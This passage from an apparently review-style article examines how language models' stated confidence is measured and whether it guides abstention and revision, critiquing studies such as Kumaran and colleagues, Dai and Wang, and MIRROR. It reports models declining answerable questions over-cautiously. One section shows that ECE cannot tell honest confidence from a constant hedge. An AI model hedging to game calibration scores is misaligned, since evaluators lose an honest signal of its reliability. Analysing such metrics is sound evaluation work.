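The error can be large. Consider an ideal observer that gets 84% of two-way questions right and bases its confidence on all the evidence it has. If it calls itself confident on 97% of its right answers and 86% of its wrong ones, its type-2 d′ is 0.82. If it is much stricter, and calls itself confident on only 19% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, its type-2 d′ is 1.50, although its evidence has not changed. Leniency lowers the score. Gemini was the most lenient of the three models, so its last place may partly reflect how readily it says "yes". (TriviaQA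 questions are not two-way, so the calculation is only a guide.)

### Correcting for accuracy with meta-d′

The area under the type-2 curve accounts for leniency, but it still varies with how good a model is at the task. If a model guesses on two-way questions, half its answers are right by luck, and it has no evidence to tell which ones, so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. As the evidence improves, more of the mistakes come from borderline cases, which are easier to recognise as doubtful. An ideal observer that gets 69% of two-way questions right has an area of about 0.66, and one that gets 93% right has an area of about 0.90. Both make full use of their evidence, so the difference comes from task performance rather than self-monitoring.

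Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. It starts with ordinary d′, which measures how well the model does the type-1 task. If the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, d′ is z of the rate at which the model calls positive reviews positive, minus z of the rate at which it calls negative reviews positive. The evaluator then uses only the confidence ratings to work out the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce them, and this value is meta-d′.

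Meta-d′ and d′ share a unit, so the evaluator can divide the first by the second. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. At 0.7, according to Fleming and Lau, 30% of that evidence is lost by the time the observer rates its confidence.

Servajean and Servajean measured it for three models on three two-choice tasks: judging whether a phrase is positive or negative, whether a sentence comes from speech or writing, and whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each model judged 20,000 items in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each cell lists d′, the ratio and the area under the type-2 curve, in that order.

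| Model | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.24 / 0.86 / 0.87 | 2.31 / 0.87 / 0.73 | 2.84 / 0.83 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 / 0.69 / 0.80 | 2.52 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 1.26 / 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.27 / 0.90 / 0.85 | 2.30 / 0.77 / 0.67 | 1.24 / 0.69 / 0.55 |

All the ratios are below 1, so every model's confidence reflected less information than its answers did. GPT-5's ratio barely changes from task to task, but its area falls from 0.87 to 0.73 when it sorts speech from writing. The drop is mostly because GPT-5 is worse at the sorting itself, so the area alone would exaggerate the decline in its self-monitoring. The two measures can also give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the first task has a larger area but a smaller ratio than Mistral on the second.

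Accuracy may explain only part of the drop in area. On the second and third tasks the models used fewer of the five ratings, and Mistral used essentially two, so many right and wrong answers shared a rating. These ties pull the area towards 0.5. When Servajean and Servajean compared models within one task, where accuracy was usually similar, the area and the ratio mostly gave similar results.

Meta-d′ was designed for two-choice tasks, but most questions people ask chatbots are open-ended, so Park and colleagues chose type-2 d′ instead. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge recent work challenging the claim that the ratio is fully independent of accuracy and overall confidence.

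### When and how to ask

All these formulas take the confidence as given, but the number depends on when and how the evaluator asks for it.

A question asked before the model answers, such as Park and colleagues' "do you know?", is about whether it generally knows the answer. The model has not yet given an answer to stand by, and it might be right that it usually knows but still answer wrongly this time. A question asked afterwards is about one specific answer, which the model may by then have reasons to defend. Most studies of stated confidence ask for the answer and the rating in a single prompt.

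A third option is wagering, which Fleming and Lau list among the established methods with people. Koriat and Goldsmith's students in effect placed a bet whenever they volunteered an answer. A bet gives people a reason to take the judgment seriously, but like abstention, it depends on their caution as well as their confidence.

Servajean and Servajean came close to this with a second experiment on the same three tasks. They told the models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk, and measured how much the models then avoided it. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's cut-off between the two answers moved by about 1.1 standard deviations in whichever direction the warning implied. DeepSeek and Mistral moved less, and in a few cases their shift was not detectable.

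A model with no sense of doubt could produce such a shift by switching some of its answers at random, but that would lower d′. In 23 of the 27 comparisons between prompts, d′ showed no clear change, so the switches seem to have fallen mainly on borderline cases. The experiment can't show whether the models would have acted on their stated confidence, because they weren't asked to state any.

The evaluator must also choose the form of the reply:

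- Words or numbers. The model writes "80%", or picks a phrase from a list that runs from "very low" to "very high", and the evaluator converts the phrase to a number.
- Token probability. The evaluator reads off the probability that the model's output layer gave to the text of the answer. This needs no extra question, but it measures how likely the wording was, and a correct answer with several equally good wordings can have a low probability.
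- P(True). This is the measure behind Moon's external rule, the probability that the model gives to "true" when it judges an answer.

Different forms of confidence can rank the same models differently. Park and colleagues scored two small versions of Qwen2.5 on their written "yes" or "no" and on the probability behind the "yes". The 3-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 1.5-billion one on the written replies (type-2 d′ of 0.29 against 0.20) but worse on the probabilities (area under the curve of 0.60 against 0.67).

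Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, further complicates the use of token probability as a measure of confidence. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave 8,000 factual questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at seven temperatures, and used the average token probability of each answer as its confidence. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15 for every model on both sets of questions, while accuracy fell, from 59% to 34% in one model.

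Cacioli's explanation is that the extra randomness spread out the probabilities and separated wrong answers more clearly, without the models learning anything new about their limits. His grading program also marked many correct answers as wrong, at a rate he estimates at 30%, so the exact areas are uncertain. He expects the comparison between temperatures to hold because the same questions cause grading errors at each temperature.

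### Does a 0–20 scale work better than 0–100?

Most researchers who ask a model for numerical confidence use a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang tested whether the choice of scale matters. They gave six models about 3,100 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and asked for confidence on scales of different lengths. They used a seventh model only in this comparison of scale lengths.

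On the 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers. The three most common made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

The 0–20 scale gave better results for all seven models. The average ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 0.82, compared with 0.76 on the 0–100 scale and 0.70 on a 0–5 scale. For GPT-5.2, the ratio rose from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.95 on the 0–20 scale, and two other prompts produced the same gain. Accuracy hardly changed. Dai and Wang recommend 0–20 as an alternative to the usual scale.

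The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Dai and Wang's formula for meta-d′ computes type-2 d′ at a fixed cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale instead of using the usual fit to an ideal observer. Type-2 d′ depends on how readily a model reports high confidence, and changing the scale can change which answers pass the cut-off. For example, an answer rated 90 out of 100 is not "above 0.9", but it would pass if the model rated it 19 out of 20. The area under the type-2 curve would avoid this problem, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

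The improvement in calibration has a similar weakness. With bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 8.2 points on the longer scale to 5.4 on the shorter one. With bins that held equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 5.1 to 4.8. LLaMA-4-Maverick shows the same pattern, with a fall from 11.5 to 8.2 under equal widths and from 7.8 to 7.5 under equal numbers. Most of the apparent gain came from how the replies fell into the bins. (The preprint's ECE figures for the same condition also differ a little from table to table.)

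The results on unusual scales are easier to trust because they need no cut-off. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of replies, depending on the model, were clearly outside the range. More than half the replies were still multiples of five. A stated confidence of 95 therefore partly reflects a tendency to choose round numbers, and an evaluator should look at the spread of replies before relying heavily on any score.

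### Whose answer is it?

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be correct, using P(True), a percentage or a worded scale.

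The table gives averages on MMLU over six open models (4 to 70 billion parameters) and the result for GPT-5.2. Each figure is the value for the model's "own" answer minus the value for the user's, in percentage points.

| Form of reply | Rise in confidence, six models | Rise in ECE, six models | Rise in confidence, GPT-5.2 | Rise in ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
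| Percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Worded scale | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

Every model was more confident in the answer when it appeared as its own. On the percentage scale, the gap was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 and 35 points for the larger Qwen3. This is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce. It fits Tsui's finding that models correct a mistake more readily in a user's message than in their own reply.

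Many of these "own" answers were not answers the model would have given. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so three out of four were wrong. The probabilities for the four options should add up to 100%, but on average they totaled 198% to 315% for "own" answers, depending on the form of reply, and 135% to 243% for the user's. Because so many of the answers were wrong and confidence was too high throughout, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration.

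The pattern also appeared in tests with open-ended questions. On GSM8K, confidence was on average 10 to 20 points higher for answers shown as the model's own, but for the larger Gemma 3 the gap was at most 3 points under any form of reply.

The versions differed in more than ownership. One prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the answer's position in the conversation also changed. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

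Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This should make its confidence scores less inflated. It is unclear whether the scores would also be better at identifying errors, because the paper reports ECE and the Brier score but not the area under the type-2 curve. If the change lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, users would find mistakes no more easily.

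### What each score rewards

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 60%, and it can tell which half each question belongs to. The table shows how it would score if it reported those probabilities, hedged by reporting 60% every time, or exaggerated them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Area under type-2 curve |
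|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 60% for everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% and 90% | 34.5 points | 0.33 | 0.81 |

ECE is the same for the honest report and the hedge, so a developer who selects models on ECE alone has no reason to prefer the honest one. Hedging successfully requires only an accurate estimate of how often the model is right on this kind of test. An evaluator can expose the hedge by changing the mix of questions. If the model still reports 60% confidence on an easier set where it gets 90% right, its ECE rises to 30 points.

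The area under the curve has the opposite weakness, since it penalizes hedging but scores exaggerated confidence the same as honest confidence. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to check the least certain answers first, but not for someone who applies a threshold, as in the scoring rules for abstention. A threshold of 75% would accept every answer from the model that says 99% and 90%.

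Of the three scores, only the Brier score puts the honest report first. If a model's chance of being right is p and it states q, its expected Brier score is

(q − p)² + p × (1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. Any exaggeration or hedging on a question makes the expected score worse.

But the last term also rewards accuracy. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and says 95% every time has a Brier score of 0.0475, less than a third of the honest model's 0.15, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is a fair way to compare methods of getting confidence from one set of answers, but a poor way to compare the self-monitoring of models that differ in accuracy.

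The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is meant for that comparison, and it can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. A model with d′ and meta-d′ both equal to 1 would have a perfect ratio of 1, higher than GPT-5's 0.86 on the positive-or-negative task. That model would get about 31% of its answers wrong, compared with around 6% for GPT-5.

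## Does a model's confidence guide whether it abstains or revises?

If abstention, self-correction and stated confidence all draw on the same monitoring, they should agree on each question. A model that is 55% confident in one answer and 95% confident in another should be more likely to decline the first question than the second, and more likely to change the first answer on review. It should also decline more questions when the penalty for errors is higher. Researchers have tested these predictions closely for abstention, but much less for revision.

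### Do models decline the questions they are least sure of?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment at Google DeepMind. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave the same 1,000 to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options for each question. The researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen option, then used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to roughly match how often the model was right. In the second phase, they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. They had measured confidence before adding this option, so the decision to decline can't have influenced the measurement.

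All four models abstained more often in the second phase when their confidence in the first had been lower. For GPT-4o, ten points less confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other factors Kumaran and colleagues tested, such as a question's general difficulty or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text.

However, the models were not very good at choosing which questions to decline. The last two columns of the table show estimates of how many right and wrong answers each model withheld, assuming that a model forced to answer in the second phase would have scored as well as it did in the first.

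| Model | Right when it had to answer | Questions declined | Right when it chose to answer | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 53% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 25% | 31% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 39% | 53% |

(The accuracy on chosen questions follows from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's own figures for Gemma and Qwen are slightly higher.)

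GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only five points higher. The withdraw delta comes to between 6 and 14 points for the four models. GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than its choices did, with an area under the type-2 curve of 0.75. If a program had declined the 57% of questions with the lowest token probability, roughly 80% of the remaining answers would have been right, instead of 69%. (This estimate assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.)

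The prompt may explain part of the gap. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and an instruction to choose the fifth option unless another was clearly correct. A model could therefore abstain because it judged all four other options wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Their results therefore apply to models that abstain fairly often.

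### Changing the confidence inside a model

A correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, because a rare name in a question might lower a model's confidence and separately make it decline to answer. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore used activation steering to intervene inside Gemma 3 27B.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged Gemma's activations for 25 questions it had answered with high confidence, and subtracted the average for 25 it had answered with low confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference did not come from some being right and others wrong. The researchers then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 other questions.

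Gemma declined about 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect when a model answers more doubtful questions.

The experiment shows that this internal pattern affects whether Gemma answers, but it is less clear that the pattern represents Gemma's estimate of being right. The researchers chose the 50 questions using the probability of the best real option minus the probability of the option to decline. The pattern therefore includes Gemma's inclination to decline, and weakening that inclination would reduce abstention whatever Gemma's estimate of being right.

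Their analysis of the mechanism has a similar problem. It attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from the option to decline towards the real options. But Gemma declines when the option to decline has the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Kumaran and colleagues took the pattern from the second phase because standard practice is to derive it in the setting where it will be applied. A pattern from the first phase, when the model could not yet decline, would give a cleaner test of confidence.

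### Telling the model where to draw the line

In the fourth phase, the models were prompted to estimate silently how likely their answer was to be right, and to give it only if that estimate was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and each model's confidence from the first phase still helped predict which questions it would decline to answer.

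Kumaran and colleagues fitted a rule to these decisions that gives the chance that a model declines to answer, given its confidence and the threshold. The table shows the threshold at which a model with 80% confidence is equally likely to decline or answer. It also shows how much the threshold must rise for the chance of declining to go from 20% to 80%, which we can calculate from the slope of the fitted rule.

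| | Threshold for an even chance of declining | Rise needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction exactly | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 46 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76 | 109 |
| Qwen 80B | 67 | 81 |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer even when its confidence was 80%.

DeepSeek answered too readily, since the fitted rule gives about 96 for a question of average difficulty. The paper describes DeepSeek as essentially well calibrated, and the figure of 76 makes it look nearly exact, but that figure leaves out the part of the rule that depends on a question's difficulty. DeepSeek also responded so gradually that raising the threshold from 0 to 100 would not take its chance of declining from 20% to 80%.

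Some of this blur probably comes from the measurement, because token probability is only an approximate reading of whatever the model uses to decide. Wording mattered as well. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one under which it always declined at a threshold of 100%. A prompt chosen in this way shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not how well it usually does. (Moon, who did not select prompts like this, found almost no response in smaller models.)

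Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the threshold changes the rule for deciding and leaves the underlying confidence largely unchanged. Their data can't establish that confidence is largely unchanged, because they measured it only in the first phase, before any threshold appeared.

### Stated confidence tracks abstention better than errors

After the first phase, the researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The model replied with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

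The table compares this stated confidence with token probability. The columns headed "Errors" give the area under the type-2 curve, where 0.5 is chance. The columns headed "Abstention" show how well each measure predicts which questions the model declined in the second phase. A score of 0 means the prediction is no better than one based only on the model's overall abstention rate. These predictions also use controls such as question difficulty, and one column shows how well the controls alone predict abstention.

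| Model | Errors: stated | Errors: token | Abstention: controls only | Abstention: stated | Abstention: token | Abstention: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

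Stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors in three of the four models, yet it predicted abstention about as well as token probability did. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study showed a milder form of this pattern. Their confidence tracked which answers they volunteered more closely than which were correct. Confidence and abstention can therefore agree with each other while both are poor guides to correctness. If a model states low confidence in an answer and then declines the question, the two measures agree, but the answer may well have been right.

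The two measures together predicted abstention best in every model. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of the answer, and not just the strength of the process that produced it. They acknowledge that their results don't prove this. Two imperfect measures of the same quantity would also predict abstention better together than either would alone.

Gemma's activations provide better evidence that stated confidence and token probability come from two different sources. Activations from just before the model answered predicted each measure far better than the other measure did. This would be surprising if the two measures differed only by random error.

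The paper's results here count against its further suggestion that models can detect errors using information that token probability misses. A classifier trained on the same activations to recognise right answers had an area under the curve of 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for token probability. Any information the classifier added to the two confidence measures did not help to predict abstention.

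The activations predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures, with an area under the curve of 0.77. Something besides measured confidence evidently affects the decision, but it has not yet been identified.

### A penalty in place of a threshold

A user who doesn't state a confidence threshold might still make clear that a mistake would be serious. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models would respond to a penalty for errors. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The prompt did not state the threshold implied by these scores, so the models had to work it out. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from HLE and GSM8K, which supplied 128 questions each.

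The models' abstention rate and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. The researchers also tried a second version of the prompt, which instructed the models to abstain if their confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule for the models, accepting an answer only if its stated confidence was above the threshold. The table shows average HLE scores for six of the models at penalties of 10 or more, where a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The scores are divided by one plus the penalty, so an error always subtracts a little under 1.

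| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

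On HLE, the rule improved the scores of all ten models, but all ten stayed below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The rule helped by withholding more answers, and the models' confidence was not good enough to pick out answers worth giving. The results are more encouraging on GPQA Diamond, where the rule again improved every model's score averaged over all penalties, and nine of the ten ended above zero.

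The low scores on HLE have more than one cause. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% and still answered most questions, so its decisions conflicted with its confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash more often stated a confidence above the threshold, so its decisions to answer were consistent with its confidence. Its larger problem was overconfidence, with an ECE of 73 points. A better rule for deciding when to answer would fix GPT-5-nano's problem but not Gemini's overconfidence.

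These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues. If a model declines every question on which its confidence is below 30%, whatever the penalty, its confidence determines which questions it declines, but its abstention rate doesn't change with the stakes. Models in the DeepMind experiment did respond to thresholds, but the prompt stated the threshold and spelled out the comparison. In the penalty experiment, the models had to work out the threshold from a number of points.

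### Splitting the task into steps

Perhaps the models can do each part of this task but fail to combine them. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* on six models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, GPQA and MedQA (medical licensing exam questions).

The researchers first set payoffs under which a right answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. On GPQA questions, the models still declined only 6% to 42% of the time. When the same payoffs applied to a pure gamble, a choice among four boxes with no question to answer, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently act on the payoffs, but mostly failed to do so when they also had a question to answer. Moon's small models likewise made the comparison better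 in the abstract than with a real answer in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues then tried two ways of separating the steps. A stepwise prompt told the model to answer the question, estimate its confidence and weigh the expected value, all in one reply. Prompt chaining put each step in a separate call and passed the result to the next. The table gives average scores over the six models. A model scores 1 if every answer is right and 0 if it declines every question.

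| Prompt | MedQA, +1 or −8 | MMLU, +1 or −8 | GPQA, +1 or −8 | GPQA, +8 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Stepwise prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Prompt chaining | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

When the penalty for an error was eight times the reward for a right answer, chaining greatly reduced the losses. The stepwise prompt, which listed the same steps, hardly helped. Wu and colleagues conclude that separate calls lead models to do expected-value reasoning that they otherwise tend to skip. In one sampled reply without this reasoning, a model was 95% confident but argued that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. The expected value of answering was in fact positive (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55).

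Even with chaining, the models scored worse on GPQA than they would have by declining every question. Chaining also did slightly worse than the plain prompt when a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. With four options, even a blind guess gains points on average under that scoring, so a model should never decline. The first call in the chain used the same wording as the plain prompt, so the lower score must come mostly from questions the models needlessly declined. Some of chaining's gain at high penalties may therefore come from more caution overall, not better use of confidence.

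### Taking the decision away from the model

A developer could instead let a program decide when a model must hand over a task. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this with 16 models on 597 tasks. Each task had two parts that drew on different skills, and the model could do each part itself, use a tool or hand it over.

In an earlier test, Wang measured each model's accuracy in eight domains and called a domain weak if the model scored below its own median there. The main score, the confident failure rate, is the share of weak-domain parts that the model went ahead with and got wrong.

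| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own performance | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores from the earlier test | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| A program uses the scores to decide what the model hands over | 0.143 |

Showing the models their own scores made no significant difference. Adding an instruction helped by about nine points, so the abstract's claim that "only architectural constraint is effective" is too strong, although the program had by far the largest effect.

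Much of that effect follows from how the score is calculated. It counts only failures in weak domains, and the program was designed to take weak-domain tasks away from the model. A program that handed over every task would score zero, the best possible result. The model would have failed 61.3% of the tasks this program handed over, about the same as its failure rate without help, so the program was probably no better than chance at picking out failures within the weak domains.

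The overall success rate is a fairer measure because it also depends on who takes over. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when whoever took over got 50.2% of the parts right. Wang estimates that it would rise by 25 percentage points if they got 80% right.

Wang also compared the program with rules that hand over individual questions when the model's confidence is low. With the same number of handovers, the confident failure rate was about 30% under these rules and zero under routing by domain. However, the comparison favours routing by domain because the score doesn't count the errors that a confidence-based rule also catches in the model's strong domains.

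The preprint describes its results as a gap between knowing and doing, but its main measure of knowing does not involve confidence. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it also places a bet and its accuracy when it answers freely. An absolute difference can't be negative, so the finding that it is positive for every model is not evidence of overconfidence. (Some figures also conflict. The text puts the highest failure rate with no help at 0.937, while the main table lists one model at 1.000.)

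The experiment is still useful as a test of a different kind of self-knowledge, because a score for a whole domain describes a model's general record rather than its doubt about a particular question. Including that record in the prompt was not enough to make the models use it.

### Does confidence guide revision?

There is much less evidence on revision. Kumaran and colleagues cite an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*, as correlational evidence that a model's confidence predicts whether it changes its mind. They leave open whether reasoning models use confidence to decide when to check a step or go back.

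For each question, the researchers checked whether the option a model had rated most probable in the first phase still ranked above the other three real options in the second.

| Model | Same option ahead, questions it answered | Same option ahead, questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 92% | 67% |
| Qwen 80B | 90% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 67% |

The leading answer was less stable on questions the models declined to answer. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that a model reassesses the options when its confidence is low. A simpler explanation is that when two options are nearly tied, almost any change to the prompt can reverse their order.

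The same problem affects any correlation between confidence and revision. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 55% and Canberra 45%, and picks its answer at random in those proportions. If it says Sydney and someone asks again, it will switch to Canberra 45% of the time. If the probabilities were 95% and 5%, it would switch only 5% of the time. Confidence would predict revision very well, even though the model never checked its answer for mistakes.

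An evaluator could check for this by asking each question again without showing the first answer. If a review changes low-confidence answers more often than repeating the question does, the review has an effect beyond that of repetition. A stricter test would compare right and wrong first answers given with the same confidence. If the review changed more of the wrong ones, the model would be finding errors that its confidence did not reflect. Steering the model towards low confidence could then test whether low confidence causes it to revise more of its answers.

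Existing results suggest that models often don't use their confidence when they review an answer. The larger models that Chen and colleagues tested kept nearly all their answers even though their confidence was informative, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed nearly all its Codenames clues.

Part of the cause may be that a review usually presents the answer as the model's own. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, presenting answers this way raised confidence. The prompt in the DeepMind experiment also said that the model had given the answer itself, so the stated confidence there may be too high.

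A model's confidence also may not fall after it learns that it has made mistakes. In another MIRROR experiment, 15 models received feedback on questions from one domain and then placed bets on further questions. For 14 of them, the average bet in the related domain was within 0.1 of the average bet in an unrelated domain, so the feedback had little effect specific to that domain.

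## Do the three measures rank models in the same order?

Suppose three models each get 60 of 100 questions right when they have to answer all of them. When allowed to decline questions, Model A declines 50 and gets 45 of the other 50 right. It always states 70% confidence and changes nothing on review. Model B answers everything and always states 95% confidence, but on review it corrects 20 wrong answers and changes 2 right answers to wrong ones. Model C also answers everything and changes nothing on review. It states 90% confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right.

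| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score of first responses at t = 0.75 | 30 | −60 | −60 |
| Net gain from review | 0 | +18 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error, all 100 answers | 10 points | 35 points | 0 |

Each model comes first on one measure.

B and C both have an abstention score of −60, but for different reasons. If a program withheld every answer C gave with less than 75% confidence, C would score 30, the same as A. The same program would release all of B's answers, so B's score wouldn't change. C could therefore abstain well by using its stated confidence, but it doesn't. A withholds 35 of its 40 wrong answers and only 15 of its 60 right ones, although its stated confidence never varies.

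The order also depends on whether the evaluator scores answers before or after review. After review, B has 78 right answers and 22 wrong ones, for a net score of 12 at t = 0.75 and 56 at t = 0.5, the latter ahead of A's 40.

Real rankings are harder to interpret than these. Two rankings may differ because the measures pick up different abilities, because the tests used different questions, or because the scores are noisy.

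### Keeping and withdrawing answers

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery compares 20 models on 524 items in six tasks. Five of the tasks cover learning, metacognition, social reasoning, attention and executive function. In these five, the model answers each item and then keeps or withdraws its answer, and the main score is the withdraw delta. In one item, the model has to pick the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100.

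Cacioli describes three profiles. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly every answer. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it got every question right in four of the five tasks. Eight models withdrew selectively, with an average withdraw delta of at least 15 points. The other six fell between these groups. The table shows some of the results. Both rankings exclude DeepSeek R1.

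| Model | Rank by accuracy | Rank by withdraw delta | Average withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 8 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

The battery tests a form of abstention, in which models withdraw answers they have already given. The models never had to offer a replacement, so a model with a high withdraw delta might correct none of its errors. The battery therefore can't show how the models would rank on self-correction.

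The top of this ranking depends on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a withdraw delta of 93.0 points on the 88-item executive-function task, where it was 97.7% accurate and so made two errors. The delta would match exactly if it withdrew both wrong answers and 6 of its 86 right ones. Assuming each task counts equally, keeping one of the wrong answers would have lowered its five-task average from 39.4 to 29.4 and its rank from first to fourth. Similarly, GLM-5's delta of 59.1 points on the social task comes from withdrawing three of five wrong answers and one of 111 right ones.

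Each model was also asked each question only once, so we don't know how much the scores would change on a second run. Moving the cut-offs that define the profiles by five points changes the classification of 9 or 10 of the 20 models.

### Asking for help beforehand

In the sixth task, the model first chooses whether to answer directly, take a hint, or decline. A direct answer earns full credit if it is right, an answer given after a hint earns half credit, and declining earns a quarter. Across the 20 models, the share of direct answers had a correlation of only 0.17 with the withdraw delta (95% interval −0.29 to 0.57).

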